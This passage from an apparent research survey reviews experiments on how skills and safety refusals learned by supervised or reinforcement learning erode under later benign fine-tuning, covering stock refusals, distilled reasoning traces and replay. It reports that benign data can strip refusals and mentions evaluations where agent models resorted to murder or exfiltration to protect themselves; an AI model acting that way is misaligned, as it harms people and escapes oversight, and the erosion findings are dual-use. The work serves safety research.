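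*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports experiments in which models of several sizes were trained for safety with GRPO, fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics with gentle to aggressive settings, and then tested for safety again. Safety fell as the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the model before fine-tuning grew, and larger models kept more of it. Harmless training can therefore erode safety learned from reward, but the experiment can't show whether safety learned by imitation erodes faster, because it included no matching models trained that way.

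## Experiments on whether a newly taught skill survives the next round of training

A fair test of durability needs two models that behave alike before the next round of training but learned the behaviour by different methods. Sheikh built such a pair for an arithmetic skill, a variant of the Countdown number puzzle. Sheikh started with a base model that had learned the answer format and trained one copy for 30 updates with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to make the teacher. A second model, the clone, learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 6,400 of the teacher's answers, both right and wrong, with eight answers per puzzle, and saw each answer about once. Two more models learned from only 579 of the teacher's answers and saw each one about eight times, which Sheikh calls drilling.

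All of these models were then trained for twenty updates on unrelated program puzzles, at three times the earlier learning rate. The target was just the answer, so this "answer-only" stage rewarded the models for answering without thinking first. To test whether the skill itself had survived, Sheikh opened the reasoning block for the model so that it reasoned before answering.

| Model | What it learned from | At handoff | After 20 updates | Points lost |
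|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 77.6% | 73.4% | 4.2 |
| Teacher | RL | 78.1% | 74.7% | 3.4 |
| Clone | 6,400 teacher answers, about once each | 77.9% | 75.8% | 2.1 |
| Drilled, all answers | 579 teacher answers, about 8 times each | 75.5% | 6.0% | 69.5 |
| Drilled, correct answers only | 579 teacher answers, about 8 times each | 81.5% | 11.7% | 69.8 |

The clone is a supervised copy of an RL policy, so it differs from its teacher mainly in how it learned. If imitation itself made a skill fragile, the clone should have lost more of the skill than its teacher did. It lost slightly less, though the one-point difference is too small to be meaningful with 192 test puzzles. The drilled models imitated the same teacher and lost nearly all of the skill, which suggests that repeating the same texts caused the loss.

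The comparison grew out of Sheikh's earlier study, DuraSeed (2026), which tested whether SFT and on-policy RL produce similarly capable skills that differ in durability. One DuraSeed model was trained on 579 successful answers from an RL run, repeating each about eight times. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy fell from 61.2% to 2.6% in the answer-only stage, while the RL teacher's fell from 62.2% to 59.4%. The clone gives reason to doubt the conclusion these two models alone would suggest, that RL skills last and imitated skills don't.

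The experiment is a weak test of durability because RL had taught the teacher very little. With the full allowance of 16,384 tokens, the teacher was half a point better than the starting model. The gain was larger within 4,096 tokens, but still only 7.3 points for the teacher and 2.1 for the clone. Based on those gains, the teacher retained 62% and the clone 129%, and a share above 100% suggests that the gains are too small for this measure to be reliable. The experiment therefore shows that neither method left the model fragile, but it provides little evidence about how long a large gain would last.

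Refusing a request, like deciding to search, is more a choice than a skill. When Sheikh let the models answer freely, half of the teacher's replies skipped the search after only 4.1 updates of answer-only training. The clone reached that point after 5.0 updates and the starting model after 4.9, so learning by RL didn't make the habit of searching last any longer.

Longer training gave inconsistent results. After 80 updates of the answer-only stage, the teacher's score within 4,096 tokens had fallen to 21.4%, below the starting model's 39.3%. In a rerun, the teacher still scored 53.9% after 80 updates, compared with 41.9% for the clone. Sheikh makes no claim about this later period, and the comparison at 20 updates is more reliable.

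### Repeated texts or too few problems

The drilled arithmetic models had also been trained on fewer puzzles than the clone, and on fewer answers to each puzzle. Sheikh's mathematics experiments separate these possible causes. They start from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solves 94.7% of the test problems when it reasons, and train copies of it on the model's own correct solutions to other problems. This training adds no new ability, so any later difference between the copies must come from how they were trained on the solutions.

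The drilled and once-trained copies are the two models that scored equally at handoff but differed in durability. The drilled copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each, while the once-trained copy saw 4,480 solutions once each. A third copy, the fresh-solution model, trained on the drilled copy's 579 problems in the same order and just as often, but saw a different correct solution nearly every time a problem came up. Each copy had 140 updates of 32 examples.

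Sheikh then trained the copies further in one of three ways. The first was a single pass over 8,544 everyday instructions at the original learning rate. The other two were stress tests of twenty updates each at three times that rate. One stress test used the same kind of instructions, and the other was the answer-only stage. Sheikh also ran the stress tests on copies that had learned from the solutions of gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model.

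| Solutions written by | Copy | At handoff | One pass of instructions | Stress test, instructions | Stress test, answer-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| The model itself | Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| The model itself | Fresh-solution | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Drilled | 95.0% | – | 33.7% | 1.1% |
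| gpt-oss-120b | Once-trained | 96.3% | – | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Fresh-solution | 96.0% | – | 95.4% | 95.4% |

The fresh-solution model was trained on as few problems as the drilled one but kept its skill through every stage, so repeating the same texts must be what harmed the drilled model. The rows for gpt-oss-120b matter more for safety, since developers often distil a safety policy from a stronger teacher. When the student imitated each of that teacher's texts only once, its mathematics held up as well as before. However, the traces moved the student only slightly towards gpt-oss-120b, and the result might differ for a safety policy that changes the student's behaviour a great deal.

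The size of the damage depended mostly on the learning rate of the later training. At the original rate, the drilled copy lost about 13 points more than the once-trained one, whether the instruction training ran for twenty updates or sixty. At three times that rate, it lost 36.2 points more after twenty updates and 55.2 more after sixty. The extra loss in the instruction stress test also varied across four sets of drilled problems, from 12.6 to 61.1 points. Sheikh found that the drilled copy also lost more in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and in Nemotron 3 Nano, which comes from another model family.

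It is also unclear how many passes are too many. The 9B copy was almost unharmed after 3.3 passes over its solutions, but by then the larger Qwen model and Nemotron had each begun to break in one of the stress tests. The arithmetic models lost about 18 points after 3.3 passes. Safety datasets that reuse a few fixed refusal texts over several passes could have the same problem, though Sheikh did not test refusals.

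### Suppression and erasure

A drilled model that fails after later training may have lost its ability or may have stopped using it. The drilled copies often stopped partway through a problem. After the answer-only stage, the median response was 103 tokens, compared with 1,294 for the once-trained copy. Sheikh added the word "Wait" whenever the model stopped early, to make it continue. This recovered 41% of the extra loss from the instruction stress test but only 6.5% of the loss from the answer-only stage. The small recovery after the answer-only stage looked like evidence that the ability was gone.

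Five updates of mathematics training restored almost all of the drilled copy's accuracy, and the first update raised it from 59.3% to 84.7%. Even the copy that had fallen to 1.1% was back at 91.5% after five updates. Sheikh then retrained two of the broken copies on reasoned answers to everyday chat prompts, with almost no mathematics in them. After twenty updates they scored 94.0% and 92.3%. A model can't relearn competition mathematics from chat, so the training that lowered their scores must have suppressed the ability without erasing it.

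The later training moved the drilled copy to a new state, from which it could recover quickly, rather than simply reversing the drilling and returning it to its starting point. After the instruction stress test, the copy assigned a lower probability to the solutions it had written at handoff than the untrained base model did, and its accuracy was far below the base model's 94.7%.

If refusals behave in the same way, a developer who notices the loss could restore them with little training. Until then, people would be using a model without those refusals. LoRA may have made recovery easier in these experiments, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains added matrices instead.

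Replay, in which the trainer mixes some of the old data into the new, prevented most of the damage. Sheikh replaced two of the 32 examples in each batch with solutions from the earlier training. This cut the drilled copy's extra loss after sixty updates at the original learning rate from 13.1 points to 1.1. Sheikh didn't try replay in the stress tests. Replay requires whoever does the later training to have the earlier data and want to use it, which rules out many people who fine-tune open models.

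### Where repetition doesn't explain the result

Repetition makes a model's already likely outputs even more likely, which Sheikh calls over-sharpening. It lowered the probability that the drilled copy gave to the base model's own solutions by about 10% per token, a shift of 0.111 nats. To test whether sharpening was enough to cause the damage, Sheikh trained another copy without repeating texts, on one solution per problem, sampled at a low temperature so that it contained mostly the model's most likely choices. That copy moved 0.082 nats from the base model, about three quarters as far. It scored 93.1% at handoff and 95.0% and 92.4% after the two stress tests. So a large divergence at handoff doesn't by itself make a skill fragile, unless there is a threshold between 0.082 and 0.111 nats.

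A small divergence doesn't guarantee that the skill survives, either. In an exploratory arithmetic run, Sheikh mixed fresh samples from the starting model into the drilling, which reduced the divergence to 0.0085 nats, but the model still lost 27.1 points in the answer-only stage. Sheikh suggests that drilling might leave the added LoRA matrices unusually sensitive to change, though nobody has tested this directly. After a single update of the answer-only stage, the loss on the next batch roughly doubled in the drilled arithmetic models but fell in the teacher and the clone, which fits this explanation.

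DuraSeed reports another exception. One of its models learned from solutions written by a deterministic program and went over them about 11 times. In twenty updates of answer-only training, its score within 4,096 tokens fell from 58.9% to 40.6%, a loss of 18.2 points, while the drilled models lost between 53 and 59. The program's solutions are short, are unlike anything the model would write, and teach a procedure the starting model lacked. Sheikh also averaged the training loss differently in that run. Any of these differences could explain why more repetition did less harm.

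The most important exception is an experiment that taught a new skill. The base model could already do the task in the mathematics experiments, so Sheikh chose one it could almost never do. It multiplied two five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens only 0.2% of the time. Nearly all of the later ability therefore came from training, so the retained share shows how much of the trained skill survived.

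| Copy | At handoff | After 60 gentle updates | Retained share | After the stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 37.9% | 26.6% | 70% | 0.1% |
| Once-trained | 66.3% | 50.8% | 77% | 0.4% |
| Fresh-solution | 58.1% | 38.7% | 66% | 0.4% |

Drilling mainly made the model learn less. Gentle instruction training then erased a good part of what all three copies had learned, and the stress test destroyed the skill in all of them. Fresh solutions did not protect the new skill, although they had completely protected an existing ability. All three copies learned by SFT, so it is unknown whether RL would have done better. With a starting accuracy of 0.2%, RL would have had almost no correct answers to reward.

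A safety policy probably falls between these cases. Most models sometimes refuse requests even before safety training, but the exact distinction a particular policy makes, such as between general information about a poison and instructions for using it, may be new to them. The results for mathematics would apply better to the general tendency to refuse, and the base-7 results to such distinctions.

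Sheikh's study is unusually careful for its size. Sheikh published predictions with numerical thresholds before each experiment and reported all 70 of them, including the 17 that failed, 12 of them about the arithmetic task. But it is the work of one researcher and used a single RL teacher. All training used LoRA, and the later stage continued to train the same added matrices in each model. Larger matrices didn't change the result, but full fine-tuning might.

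### When SFT follows RL

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* that a model's performance drops substantially when it switches from RL to SFT, which is one practical reason to run SFT first. They suggest that SFT changes the weights much more than RL does and so overwrites what RL taught. This would make skills learned by RL easier to erase than skills learned by SFT, at least when the later training is also SFT, the method most people use to fine-tune a released model.

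Yuan and colleagues measured the size of each layer's update as the distance between its weights before and after training, $\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert_2$. SFT changed every layer much more than RL did. They present the distances in a chart and give no overall ratio. They give numbers for a different test, in which they deleted a random part of each update to see how much of it mattered.

| Part deleted | SFT | RL |
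|---|---|---|
| Half of the gradient entries at each step | Ends 0.7 points lower | Ends 4.23 points lower |
| Half of the total weight change, after training | 29.3% → 28.4% | 35.5% → 29.9% |

Accuracy here is an average over six reasoning benchmarks. SFT's updates contain a lot of redundancy, and randomly deleting a tenth of the weight change slightly improved the SFT model's accuracy, to 29.6%. RL's updates are smaller and have little redundancy. By this measure, a skill learned by RL is easier to damage than one learned by SFT. However, random deletion only crudely approximates further training, which changes weights in particular directions.

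Yuan and colleagues present the idea that SFT overwrites RL as a hypothesis, and they add that the conclusion might reverse if RL made the larger updates. This explanation attributes the loss to how much the later training changes the model, and leaves open whether a skill learned by SFT would have survived any better. Testing that would require a model that learned the same reasoning by SFT and then went through the same second round.

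Their remedy, MIFO, provides some support for the idea that SFT overwrites what RL taught. It alternates RL with short periods of SFT, during which it freezes the parameters that RL had changed most and trains only on the tokens the model is least certain about. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, plain alternation averaged 34.0% on the benchmarks, freezing raised this to 38.4%, and freezing with token selection reached 40.0%. Freezing ought to help if SFT overwrites RL, but it might also help by limiting overfitting, and token selection alone did slightly better than freezing alone, at 39.2%. Comparisons between training recipes also need some caution. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), describes work that traced some recipes' reported advantages over ordinary SFT followed by RL to bugs in the training framework. Once the researchers had fixed the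 bugs, the ordinary pipeline did best.

*Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) reports that SFT and RL updates are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity between 0.0001 and 0.001, where 1 would mean the same direction and −1 the opposite. An SFT update perpendicular to an earlier RL update can't cancel it. The change that RL made is still in the weights, even if the model's behaviour no longer shows it, which fits suppression better than overwriting. The similarity between one SFT update and another was ten to a hundred times larger in magnitude, so later SFT might interfere more with a skill learned by SFT than with one learned by RL. This is only weak evidence that RL is more durable, because the comparison measures angles between updates, not whether a skill survives.

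*When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) found that following SFT with RL didn't protect skills from later training. One model was trained on five tasks in sequence with SFT alone, and another with SFT and then GRPO on each task. Both ended up scoring zero on the first four tasks. RL had added little to begin with, raising the first task's score only from 39.93% to 41.20%. The paper also found that a skill can disappear suddenly. When a model was trained on a third task at a very low learning rate, it still scored 79.41% on the second task after 30 updates, but zero after 35. Lower learning rates delayed the drop but didn't produce a model that could do both tasks well.

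Other work on sequences of tasks favours RL. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) describes a finding that tasks conflict considerably when a model learns them one after another by SFT, and much less when it learns them by RL. But such a comparison changes the method for every task in the sequence. If the first task survives better in the RL sequence, the reason could be that RL taught it or that RL taught the tasks after it. The experiments on forgetting give reason to suspect that the later training makes the difference.

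RL can also undo what SFT taught. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that a high score after SFT doesn't guarantee a high score after later RL. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) extends this to models whose SFT data contained corrupted reasoning. For these models, losing what SFT taught is an improvement, but it would count as a failure on a test that measures only durability.

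### What the model saw before post-training

Two models that perform a skill equally well before the next round of training can differ in how well they retain it because of their pretraining, which comes before any SFT or RL. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch in three stages. They pretrained the models on ordinary web text, post-trained them on a specialized collection, such as writing about music, and then fine-tuned them on something else, such as chemistry. Some of the models also saw part of the specialized collection during pretraining, at most once.

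All models then trained on the music collection until they stopped improving. By that point they predicted held-out music text about equally well, regardless of how much music they had seen in pretraining. After the chemistry training, the models that had seen more music in pretraining predicted music text better.

The models that saw music during pretraining had also seen more of it in total, which alone could have explained the result. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a fixed amount of music, splitting a single pass over the collection between pretraining and post-training. Moving music into pretraining made models worse at music at handoff, before the chemistry training, but better after it. A developer who chose between these models by their handoff scores would have picked the one whose music skill was less durable.

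They explain the effect with a two-layer linear network, in which the strength of each feature is a product of two weights, $w = ab$. If a task calls for strength $\beta$, gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights at rates proportional to

$$\dot a \propto b\,(\beta - ab), \qquad \dot b \propto a\,(\beta - ab)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both zero, training cannot change either one, so a feature that pretraining left at zero will not appear in post-training. The network has to learn the new task by changing features that it also uses for other things. Suppose one of these shared features has strength 1 after pretraining and the music task requires strength 3. Post-training raises it to 3, and if chemistry requires strength 1, the next round of training lowers it back to 1.

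Early exposure allows a separate music feature to form. If music makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the pretraining data, the feature's effective strength in that data is $\alpha\beta$, which may be enough for it to start forming even when $\alpha$ is small. Post-training then strengthens it. Chemistry doesn't activate the feature, so chemistry training sends no gradient through it and leaves it unchanged.

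Feng and colleagues used models of 135 million parameters, with fewer runs at 1 billion, and measured prediction loss because models this small do poorly on actual tasks. All of the post-training was SFT, and the pattern held when the data were instructions instead of music. Applying dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, in post-training improved retention further. So did mixing in 1% general web text, though this helped less at the larger size.

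For safety, the result means that comparing two released models, one with mostly imitated safety and one with mostly RL-trained safety, can't show which method produces longer-lasting safety. One developer may have had more refusals and policy documents in the pretraining data, and that alone could make its model more durable. Starting both methods from the same pretrained model removes this problem, but RL can still only reward answers that the model already gives sometimes. If behaviour rooted in pretraining lasts longer, as Feng and colleagues' theory implies and Sheikh's base-7 results suggest, then RL-trained safety could look more durable simply because RL taught the model less that was new.

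## Safety taught by imitation and then fine-tuned

Sheikh's experiments measured how long arithmetic and mathematics skills last, and refusals may behave differently. Zhang and colleagues tested refusals directly by comparing stock refusals with explanations. In the full experiment, they trained each of three base models with SFT, first on safety and then on harmless instructions. They kept the method the same and varied the text of the safe answers, so the results show how much durability depends on what a model imitates.

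### Stock refusals and answers written for the request

In the first round, each model trained on 9,000 benign instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. The harmful prompts came from a different collection for each model: Do-Not-Answer for Qwen2.5-7B, SorryBench for Mistral-7B and BeaverTails for Llama-3-8B. Zhang and colleagues paired them with three kinds of safe answer:

- Stock refusals, drawn at random from a list of fixed sentences.
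- The teacher's ordinary answers, written by the instruction-tuned version of the same model.
- Natural answers, which the teacher wrote after an instruction to analyse how and why the request was harmful. The student learned to give them without that instruction, so this is a small case of context distillation.

Zhang and colleagues weakened the refusals of their safety-trained teacher, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get natural answers from it. When they only asked it for the analysis, 94% of its answers still opened with a conventional refusal, and they averaged 36 words. They then trained the teacher for one pass on 100 harmful examples and removed the direction in its internal activity associated with refusing. After both steps, 0.2% of its answers opened with a conventional refusal, and the average length was 117 words.

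The second round used 10,000 benign instructions from Alpaca, a common instruction-tuning dataset. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to the 520 requests in AdvBench, as rated by a judge model. Since the rates before safety training are missing, the last column shows the highest possible retained share, calculated as if the base model always answered harmfully.

| Model | Safe answers | Harmful at handoff | Harmful after 10,000 benign examples | Highest possible retained share |
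|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Teacher's ordinary answers | 46.5% | 63.8% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural answers | 28.8% | 58.7% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | Stock refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | Teacher's ordinary answers | 18.3% | 73.2% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural answers | 10.5% | 70.1% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35% |
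| Llama-3-8B | Teacher's ordinary answers | 37.7% | 68.7% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural answers | 35.1% | 60.6% | 61% |

Safety learned from stock refusals was the least durable in all three models, for any plausible harmful rate in the base model. Natural answers produced the safest model both before and after fine-tuning, but some of their final lead existed before fine-tuning began. Only in Llama did they retain a clearly larger share of their safety gain than the teacher's ordinary answers did. The two were about equal in Mistral, and in Qwen the ordinary answers retained more unless the base model's harmful rate was below about 71%.

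A developer who distils safety from an aligned teacher trains the student on something like the teacher's ordinary answers, not a few stock refusals. The results for models trained on stock refusals therefore probably overstate how fragile distilled safety usually is.

Other graders mostly agreed that natural answers made Llama safer at handoff. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked 35.6% of Llama's answers as unsafe after training on natural answers and 44.6% after training on stock refusals. The order reversed when Zhang and colleagues counted only answers with fairly detailed, usable harmful content, which made up 5.2% after natural answers and 4.0% after stock refusals. Natural answers didn't make Llama much more likely to refuse in general, since it declined 9.6% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, compared with 9.2% after stock refusals.

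### Stock refusals as outliers

Zhang and colleagues explain the fragility of stock refusals by calling them an "outlier mode", which has two properties. The base model would be unlikely to write the text, and the text barely changes from one harmful request to another. They measure the first property with perplexity. For an answer $r$ of $|r|$ tokens to a prompt $x$, this is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(r \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|r|}\ln p_{base}(r \mid x)\right)$$

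After training on stock refusals, Mistral gave answers with a perplexity of 30.0, compared with 2.8 after training on natural answers. A perplexity of 30 means the base model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones.

Released models show the second property too. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful requests, and about half of its answers opened with "I cannot provide information". When the instructions were benign, the most common opening appeared in around 1% of answers.

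If a stock refusal is just a string that harmful prompts trigger, a model should learn it the way it learns any other string. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal and another to answer them with a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject. Both models reproduced their sentence almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even for harmful prompts they hadn't trained on. A third model, trained on natural answers, never came close to matching its targets word for word. The measure partly explains this contrast, because a model can't be expected to guess the exact wording of an answer to a new prompt.

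They also compared the gradients that different answers produce, which show how strongly and in what direction a training step would change the weights. They used four harmful prompts, the final output layer of Llama-3-8B, and the same starting weights each time. A cosine near 0 between an answer's gradient and the stock refusal's gradient means that the two answers would change the weights in unrelated directions.

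| Answer to imitate | Loss | Gradient size | Cosine with stock refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Natural answer | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

Training a model to give natural answers changes it only a little, because the base model already gives such text a fairly high probability. In these experiments, the natural answers lasted longer than the stock refusals, which required a larger change. This is some evidence against the idea that a model loses its safety more easily if it changed less to become safe.

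The gradient test doesn't show which feature of natural answers matters. Natural answers are longer as well as more specific than stock refusals, and later tokens in a fluent paragraph are usually easy to predict, which lowers the average loss. A thousand natural answers also contain much more text than a thousand stock refusals. Stock refusals also repeat the same few sentences, and repetition alone made skills fragile in Sheikh's experiments.

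Perplexity predicted the loss of safety only moderately well. Its correlation with the rise in harmfulness was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each of the three model-and-dataset pairs, and 0.28 across all three combined. Below a perplexity of about 3, more natural text brought no proportional benefit.

Even these correlations may overstate the support for the theory, because a model that never became safe has low perplexity and little safety to lose. In one variant, Llama learned from answers that began harmfully and then switched to a stock refusal. It answered 77.4% of requests harmfully before the second round and 82.0% after it, and the perplexity of its answers was 3.6, about the same as with natural answers. It mostly kept writing the harmful text that the base model would have written, but it looks like a success on the graph of perplexity against lost safety because it had little safety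 to lose.

### The same choice under preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues also varied the source of the safe answers used in DPO. They started from three instruction-following models with no explicit safety training. They trained one copy of each on pairs of better and worse answers from an existing safety dataset, and the other on pairs of the model's own answers. To make the second set, the model wrote 50 answers to each prompt and separate models scored them for helpfulness and harm. The researchers then built pairs that favoured answers that were both safe and helpful. The second round of training was again benign SFT on Alpaca.

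| Model | Source of the pairs | Harmful at handoff | Harmful after benign SFT | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Dataset | 0.1% | 75.4% | 75.3 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Model's own answers | 0.2% | 71.3% | 71.1 points |
| Alpaca-7B | Dataset | 66.3% | 86.8% | 20.5 points |
| Alpaca-7B | Model's own answers | 58.1% | 84.4% | 26.3 points |
| Vicuna-7B | Dataset | 7.6% | 48.5% | 41.0 points |
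| Vicuna-7B | Model's own answers | 3.5% | 45.8% | 42.3 points |

The models trained on their own answers ended slightly safer, by 2 to 4 points. In Alpaca and Vicuna, however, they lost at least as much safety as the others, so most of that difference was there from the start. The choice of safe answer had a much smaller effect here than under SFT. The second set of pairs also differs in both who wrote the answers and how natural they are, so the comparison doesn't isolate either factor.

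A follow-up with Alpaca-7B isolates the effect of naturalness better. The preferred answers all came from the same pool of safe answers written by the model itself, and only the rule for choosing among them changed. Choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity gave a harmful rate of 14.8% at handoff and 58.6% after benign SFT. Choosing the one with the highest perplexity gave 12.9% and 65.8%. Choosing at random gave the lowest rate at handoff, 11.9%, and 61.0% after SFT. All these rates are much lower than in the main Alpaca runs, and the paper doesn't explain why, so they are comparable only with each other.

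Mistral's rate of harmful answers rose from almost zero to about 75% after fine-tuning, so a model that is safe after DPO doesn't necessarily stay safe. This result doesn't show whether DPO is better or worse than SFT, because the two sets of experiments used different starting models and safety data.

### Why safety fell in every arm

Even in the best SFT arm, the model ended up giving harmful answers to more than half of the requests. This may be partly because it was trained on 1,000 safe answers and later on 10,000 examples of doing what the user asks. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the benign data in the first round, so that safe answers made up more than a tenth of that round's data, safety lasted better but the model's ordinary answers got worse.

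In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that more safety data isn't enough by itself to keep a model safe after fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 harmful prompts with explicit refusals written by GPT-4o, after which it gave no unsafe answers on their test. When they then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples for 25 updates (five passes in batches of 20), its rate of unsafe answers rose to 59.6%. A copy trained on only 256 safety examples reached 85.7%. When they used LoRA instead, the rate for the model with more safety data rose to only 11.0% after 100 examples, but to 31.2% after 5,000.

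The refusals were easy to restore. After the 100-example fine-tuning, ten safety examples brought the unsafe rate back to zero. Starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered it from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. A two-word opening can't teach a model which requests are harmful, so the fine-tuning must have left much of that knowledge in place and changed how the model used it. Sheikh's broken mathematics models recovered in a similar way.

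Another explanation is that later training draws a model back towards its pretrained state, which was shaped by a huge amount of text. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an aligned Qwen2.5-7B on different fifths of one benign dataset. The examples with the largest gradients raised the success rate of attacks from 2.1% to 18.4%, while those with moderate gradients raised it to 5.8%. The large-gradient examples also left the model closer to its pretrained version and farther from its aligned one. Many of these examples asked for very short answers, which suggests that a benign example can undo alignment simply because it calls for a different format.

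However, Llama doesn't seem to have simply returned to its pretrained state when Zhang and colleagues used grade-school mathematics as the second round. The refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% after stock refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% after natural answers, both below the base model's 43% before any safety training. The grading rules, which were the same for all the models, count any reply that fails to provide the harmful content as a refusal, and base models often fail to follow instructions of any kind. Later training may have made the models better at doing what they were asked, including when the request was harmful.

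### Losing a written specification

The experiment closest to distilling a policy is in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026). It studied Qwen3-32B models trained on about 10,000 reasoning traces and answers by Claude Opus. The traces applied a written specification, a philosophy of impermanence, which should make a model less inclined to protect itself. The test measured how often the model, acting as an agent in simulated scenarios, resorted to murder or exfiltration (smuggling something out of the system). It did not measure refusal of harmful requests.

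They took a model trained this way by other researchers and fine-tuned it on Qwen3-32B's own answers to generic instructions. Training on Claude's traces had lowered the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The new training raised that score again, but at the worst point the model had lost 88% of its alignment improvement over the original Qwen. A second model, which was trained on synthetic documents about the specification before learning from the traces (a step called midtraining), lost at most 39%. Each result comes from a single run.

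The protection from midtraining fits the finding by Feng and colleagues that early exposure makes later-trained behaviour more durable. De la Fuente and Conmy also found that it matters when benign data is added. They trained their own copies on Claude's traces and either mixed in nearly 3,000 of Qwen's answers to generic prompts from the start or added them afterwards.

| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA score | Rate of misbehaviour |
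|---|---|---|
| None | about 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's traces only | 48% | 2–3% |
| Traces and Qwen's own answers, mixed from the start | 69% | 4% |
| Traces first, Qwen's own answers afterwards | 71% | 41% |

The last row comes from a separate run, so the direction is more reliable than the exact figures. Qwen wrote these answers before it had learned the specification, so training on them last probably taught it to behave as it did then. When both kinds of data were present throughout training, the model could learn to apply the specification where it was relevant and answer normally elsewhere. De la Fuente and Conmy report that models trained on the mixture also kept the behaviour better through later benign training, though they describe the detailed comparisons as suggestive.

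Behaviour learned by imitation doesn't always fade. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment training at Anthropic in which a model answered ethical dilemmas with extra instructions in its prompt, and the researchers removed those instructions before SFT. Training on well-behaved answers generated without the instructions had lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%. Answers generated with them explained the model's ethical reasons more often, and training on these lowered the rate to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues report that improvements from their alignment data and from training on documents did not degrade during later RL. But Anthropic's RL also includes environments that reward harmless behaviour, so it may have helped to maintain the improvements.

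None of these experiments included a model that had learned the same behaviour by RL and was equally safe before the later fine-tuning. The 88% loss shows that imitated alignment can be fragile, but an RL-trained model might have lost just as much. A fair comparison would also have to control for whether the teacher or the student wrote the training answers. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, two students of the same teacher were almost perfectly safe before they were trained on grade-school mathematics. Afterwards, attacks succeeded 15.5% of the time against the student that had learned from the teacher's text and 5.2% of the time against the student that had learned from the teacher's corrections to its own text.

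### Where policy-based reasoning traces fit

Policy distillation usually produces traces in which a model reasons about how a policy applies to a request and then answers. None of the experiments above compared such traces with stock refusals under the same later training, so the durability of safety learned from the traces has to be inferred.

The traces resemble natural answers in content because they discuss what is wrong with a particular request. They could still become formulaic if the teacher recited the same rules each time. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to reduce this risk. The developers generated traces with the safety policy in the prompt, rewrote them to read as general deliberation instead of recitation, and left the policy out during training.

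If a trace was written by a model very different from the student, its probability under the student may be closer to that of a stock refusal. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this in smaller experiments on concern for animal welfare and on self-preservation. Different models rewrote the same answers to bring out the reasons behind them, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student then learned from the rewrites. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lowered the student's GPQA score from about 73% to between 57% and 60%, while rewrites by the student itself or a larger Qwen model lowered it only to between 67% and 69%. The score fell further when the text was less probable under the student. But GPQA measures capability, not how durable the traits are, and GPT-4.1's rewrites taught both traits more strongly than the student's own did.

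A trace may also protect the final answer only while the model keeps reasoning. If the trace ends in a stock refusal, later training on short answers could teach the model to skip the reasoning and leave only the refusal, which Zhang and colleagues found fragile. Within a few updates, Sheikh's answer-only training made models stop searching for solutions, but nobody in these studies tried it on safety traces.

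Some evidence suggests that models process the two kinds of training differently. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found that SFT on reasoning about safety decisions produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in three model families, but that computation may not be more durable. Qwen3-32B lost what it had learned from Claude traces that were detailed, varied and full of reasons. Without a matching model trained on stock answers, we can't tell whether those qualities slowed the loss at all.

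## Safety taught by reward or preference and then fine-tuned

By 2023, the usual way to make a chat model safe was SFT followed by RL from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's preferences between answers and then scores the chat model's answers. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether that safety survives further fine-tuning. The paper used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had gone through several rounds of RLHF on safety data, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune on their own data.

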